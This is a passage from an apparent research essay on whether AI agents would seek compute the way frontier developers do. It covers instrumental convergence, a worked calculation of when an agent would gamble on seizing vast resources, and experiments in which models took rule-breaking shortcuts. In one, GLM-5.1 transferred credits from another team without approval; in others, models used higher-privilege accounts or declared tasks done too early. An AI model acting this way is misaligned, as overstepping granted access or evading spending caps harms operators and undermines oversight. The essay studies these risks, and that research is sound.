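These cases clearly contradict only one of the four predictions, the flat budget. Budgets could still flatten later if developers are approaching a level they haven't yet reached. Commercial value fits the cases best overall, mainly because xAI chose to rent its chips to a competitor. But expected revenue and rivals' budgets have risen together for years, so most of the record fits rivalry just as well.

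A fall in expected revenue would test whether developers buy compute out of appetite rather than for its commercial value, provided that they could still raise money. Anthropic, for example, can cancel about 30 percent of its $630 billion in infrastructure commitments, or about $189 billion. If its revenue forecasts worsened and it kept all of those contracts despite having nothing profitable to run on the chips, commercial value would be a poor explanation for its spending. A fall in expected revenue would be less useful for distinguishing commercial value from rivalry, because a smaller market also gives developers less to compete for.

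Separating those two motives would require the behavior of a developer's rivals to change while the market stayed the same. A government could come close to this by legally allowing developers to agree on a cap on their compute purchases, checked by outside auditors. Developers who buy chips mainly because others do should welcome a cap that binds everyone, while those who buy them because customers pay for the results should resist it or ask for generous exceptions. Some might accept it for safety, so their behavior after the cap expired would also matter.

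A limit on shares, like the one in Dean and Larsen's example, would make a good test of appetite. If only 20 percent of a developer's compute may go to research on more capable models, it has to buy five chips for every one it uses for that research. A profit-seeking developer would do this only if it could use the other four profitably. If a developer kept buying chips and left many of them idle, even though auditors had confirmed that its rivals weren't expanding, appetite would be the best explanation left.

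## What an AI agent would share with a developer

A frontier AI developer is a company, with lenders, employees and products to sell. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting, for instance by running programs or spending money, and it may have none of these. What developers' spending on compute implies about agents therefore depends on which features of a company cause that spending.

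### From companies to agents

Frontier developers are most useful as a counterexample to the claim that any capable actor that understands diminishing returns will settle for a modest amount of resources. They are capable and pursue a goal, and some of them discovered the scaling laws, yet they have multiplied their compute for six years. Whatever their motives, the general claim is false, so anyone who expects an AI agent to settle for a modest amount needs a more specific reason.

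Instrumental convergence adds a positive reason to expect agents to seek resources. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls such tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that a superintelligence's expansion might continue indefinitely "even if it were subject to steeply declining returns". People often gather wealth for status. A superintelligence with no social world would lack that motive, but it would still have reason to want more computing power than it needs to run its own mind, because the extra would let it think faster and for longer. It could use other resources to build backups and defences. Acquiring all this would also take very little initial effort, since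 it would only need to build one self-copying probe to start colonizing the reachable universe.

This conclusion depends on the low cost of acquiring resources. In the restraint argument, the best budget is a fixed sum a, which buys a/p units of compute at price p. That amount grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the argument limits an agent's holdings only while resources have a price, even though its spending is always capped. Bostrom grants that agents without a cheap way to acquire more resources may often find it not worth investing in them. Frontier developers spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so their conduct goes beyond what his argument predicts.

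Philosophers also dispute how general the thesis is. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that an agent with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has, but doesn't count power among the means that most goals share. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the claim about power contains some truth, and treats resources as one form of power. But he proves that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, an agent that accepted closer supervision to get more compute would gain power in one way and lose it in another. Tarsney finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which an agent that rents chips at the market price is far from having.

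### Seven features compared

The last column of the table gives the effect of each difference on the agent's demand for resources, compared with a developer's.

| Feature | Frontier developer | AI agent | Effect on the agent's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the goal | None so far | Often the end of an assigned task | Weaker |
| Who pays | Customers, investors and lenders | Usually its operator | Stronger |
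| Sale of output | Revenue pays for more compute | The operator usually keeps the revenue | Weaker |
| Rivals | Several close ones | Often none | Weaker |
| Cost of acquisition | Market price of chips | Anywhere from prohibitive to almost nothing | Undetermined |
| Punishment for failure | Bankruptcy | Shutdown or retraining, if anyone notices | Undetermined |
| Who decides | Executives, directors, staff and lenders | One system, or copies of it | Undetermined |

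Most tasks people give agents today can be finished, and an agent that has finished has little use for more compute. The makers of chess computers likewise had little use for more once they had beaten the world champion. An instruction to make a program run as fast as possible has no set end point, so an agent following it is more like a developer.

An agent that doesn't pay for its compute may want more than its operator would buy. Suppose compute costs $1 a unit and C units are worth 1,000 × ln C dollars to the operator, so the best purchase is 1,000 units. Suppose also that the agent has learned the benefit correctly but counts only one cent of each dollar of cost. It will want 100,000 units. Buying that many would lose the operator about $88,000, while buying 1,000 would gain about $5,900. In a test that offers only ten units, the agent underestimates the cost by $9.90 and buys all ten,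 as the operator would.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general rule that if the agent's valuation is wrong by at most ε for every available course of action, its choice is at most 2ε worse for the operator than the best one. An error that looks small in tests doesn't guarantee this, because it may be much larger for the actions an optimizer ends up choosing. The operator can still cap spending, so the agent's stronger demand matters mainly if the agent can get around the cap.

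An AI agent is less like a developer if it has no customers or rivals. A developer with customers can profitably multiply its spending if the value of its output rises as a power of compute. An agent that traded on its own account would also have customers, which would make it more like a company. Agents could also gain rivals, for instance by working for competing firms that tell them to win.

What an agent must give up to get compute could raise or lower its demand. An agent that follows the rules has to ask for more compute, and its operator may refuse. An agent willing to break the rules might take compute while giving up almost nothing, which would make a/p enormous.

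Punishment deters an agent only if it expects someone to notice and if the punishment would set back its goal. Logarithmic returns make the agent more cautious. Suppose it could try to seize 10²⁰ times its present resources, and failure would leave it with a thousandth of them. Success adds 46 to the natural logarithm of its resources, while failure subtracts 6.9, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 13 percent. An agent whose returns are proportional to its resources would accept a chance of about one in 10²⁰. Diminishing returns therefore limit the risks an agent would take for more resources, even if they don't limit how much it wants.

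Finally, lenders can slow a company down by refusing a loan, and employees can call for a slowdown. An agent has no employees to object. But it would also follow its goal more consistently than a company would, and if that goal counts costs, it would stop expanding at a/p, where a company's managers might have continued.

### Companies that chose restraint

Frontier developers are an unusual sample of companies because staying at the frontier takes a great deal of compute. A company that chose to limit its spending on compute would soon drop out of the group.

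Suppose 100 AI companies start with equal compute. Ten of them multiply it fivefold every year and ninety keep it constant. After six years, each of the ten has about 15,600 times as much compute as each of the ninety, so the five leading developers all come from those ten. If ninety companies had multiplied their compute and ten had kept it constant, the top five would still all be companies that multiplied it. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the leaders' behavior about how common that choice is. Bankruptcies distort the sample further by removing companies that multiplied their compute and ran out of money.

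The counterexample still holds despite this objection, since one company is enough to refute a general rule. But it can't be used to predict what a typical AI agent would do, because that would require knowing what most capable, goal-directed actors do.

Selection could also act on agents. If one agent in 1,000 doubled its compute every month and the others held theirs constant, it would have half of the total after ten months and 99.9 percent after twenty, even though the other 999 still had modest demands. Self-Aware Systems (2013), Omohundro's website, describes why an agent might spread by copying itself. It would lose less if one copy were destroyed, and several copies might achieve more than one. For selection to have this effect, though, agents would have to keep what they acquired, and their copies would have to seek more compute too.

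At present, developers and customers do most of the selecting among AI agents. If extra compute makes success more likely and reinforcement learning doesn't penalize its use, training will favor agents that use a lot. With a penalty, it will favor agents that use less. Customers who pay by use also have a reason to prefer agents that use less compute, unless the more expensive ones do much better work.

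### Three agents with the same returns

The effect of the goal is easiest to see when the returns are identical, so each of the three agents below gains one step of capability with every doubling of compute and pays $1 per unit.

The first has a bounded task and no rivals. The task is worth $1 million, and with 1,024 units the agent can finish it with a 1 percent chance of an undetected mistake. Each further doubling halves that chance. With C units, the expected loss from a mistake plus the compute bill comes to

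10,000 × 1,024 / C + C

dollars, which is lowest at C = 3,200. The agent triples its compute to check its work and then stops.

Bostrom describes such an agent, whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could keep acquiring resources forever to check that it had made 32, provided this cost it nothing and it had no better option. This matches the formula, under which the first agent would want 32,000 units at one cent each and as many as it could get if they were free.

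The second agent has no rivals and a goal with no ceiling. C units of compute are worth 3,200 × ln C dollars to it, so it also stops buying at 3,200 units.

The third agent competes with one equal rival for a prize worth $12,800, and each step of capability doubles an agent's odds of winning. By the contest result, each agent spends a quarter of the prize, which again buys 3,200 units.

The table shows what happens to their demand if compute gets 1.49 times cheaper every year, as it has for developers.

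| Agent | Units wanted at first | Units wanted after five years | Spending after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task, no rivals | 3,200 | 8,700 | $1,200 |
| Open-ended goal, no rivals | 3,200 | 23,500 | $3,200 |
| One rival, constant prize | 3,200 | 23,500 | $3,200 |
| One rival, prize doubling every year | 3,200 | 752,000 | $102,400 |

The agent multiplies its spending only in the last row. The agents in the other rows buy more compute because it is cheaper, and the one with the bounded task spends less than before.

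A prize could double every year if it depended on earlier spending. Suppose the two agents compete once a year for a prize worth four times their combined spending the year before. Each agent then spends twice as much every year. If the prize were worth only twice their combined spending, their budgets would stay constant, so rivalry produces exponential growth only if the prize grows fast enough.

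Even without a rival, the second agent would multiply its spending if its goal required a steady pace of improvement, or if value rose as a power of compute with a high enough exponent. An open-ended goal doesn't guarantee either condition. Bostrom points out that discounting the future need not make an agent stop expanding, because an agent that cares less about the future also cares less about future costs.

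### What agents have done in experiments

There is little direct evidence on how much compute an agent would acquire if it could choose. The available experiments are short, and none gives an agent a budget it could multiply year after year.

METR has measured how much more agents achieve when they can spend more. It gave six models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including the use of 32 GPUs. The two oldest models made no real progress. The newer models' gains rose roughly with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars, so these agents faced returns much like those of developers. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5 percent faster. Human contributors need very roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1 percent improvement, so $10,000 of their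 labor would have made training about 4 percent faster.

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people catch up with it. For the four models that made progress, the horizon was between $600 and $3,300, so spending all of a $10,000 budget on agents would not have bought the largest speedup. In a separate note on measuring ability, METR (2026) assumes that agents' returns diminish faster than people's on most tasks today, but says this could change.

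The agents also often declared the task complete without having tried very hard, even though it was open-ended and money was available. METR's software had to nudge them to continue until they reached a large token limit. While they were working, they used the chips freely. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks many of the experiments were inefficient. One would expect this of an agent that doesn't pay for its compute, but it isn't evidence that the agent would seek more compute than it has.

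Ord raises the related possibility that agents can do longer tasks partly because people spend more and more money on running them. If so, the growth in agents' compute reflects their operators' willingness to spend.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) tests whether a model can weigh costs itself by having qwen-plus choose which tools to acquire for 67 tasks, given each tool's cost. The model did not manage its acquisitions well under cost pressure, though this result comes from one model and one prompt. Even a purpose-built stopping rule acquired more information tools than necessary on 34 tasks. On four others it missed at least one supposedly required tool, but the agent still succeeded at all four.

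*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether agents acquire more than their tasks require by putting seven models in charge of an isolated Linux computer. Across 2,800 tasks, a judge model flagged unneeded resource acquisition, which includes needless data collection, at an average rate of 0.87 percent. It flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking of any kind, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The judge also flagged every run in which the researchers told a model to seek power, so the low rates don't come from an inability to detect it.

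Power-seeking was more common in longer tasks, at 8.7 percent for tasks of 16 to 20 turns and 1.0 percent for those of five or fewer. Some of this was confusion, since Gemini 2.5 Pro would finish one task and start the next without instructions. Azarm and colleagues also warn that their tasks, which had at most 25 turns, may be too short for instrumental convergence to appear.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent short of cloud credits could take some from another team without the required approval. In another, it could submit a GPU job under an account with higher privileges. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5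 had none.

Agents' use of shortcuts depended more on usefulness than on pressure. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number of shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Describing the task as critical made no difference. In versions where the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered its use by 7.6 percentage points. This supports the core idea of instrumental convergence, that agents acquire things because those things are useful to them.

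The amounts taken were limited, however. In one run, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short of what it needed to finish a bounded task, and it broke a rule by transferring exactly 500 from another team. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, as agents with explicitly logarithmic rewards. In each 100-step trial, the agent could divide up to ten units per step between two stocks. Its reward rose with the logarithm of each stock, with a penalty for imbalance. Both models tended to put everything into one stock. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the stocks from 110 and 120 to 1,076 and 154. Ending with the same total split evenly, at 615 each, would have earned about a third more reward before penalties. Because the agent could add at most ten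 units per step, the trials show how the models divided resources but not how much they would have taken without a limit.

The models mostly stayed close to a single bounded target but did worse with two. In one trial with two targets, GPT-4o mini kept one quantity near its target of 100 and pushed the other almost 11,000 above it, although the penalty for each extra unit was ten times the reward it earned. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes, including that the models started to copy their own recent actions. An agent with that flaw could pile up resources that were no use to its goal, which neither instrumental convergence nor the developers' example would predict. Both models date from 2024, so newer agents may not have the same problem.
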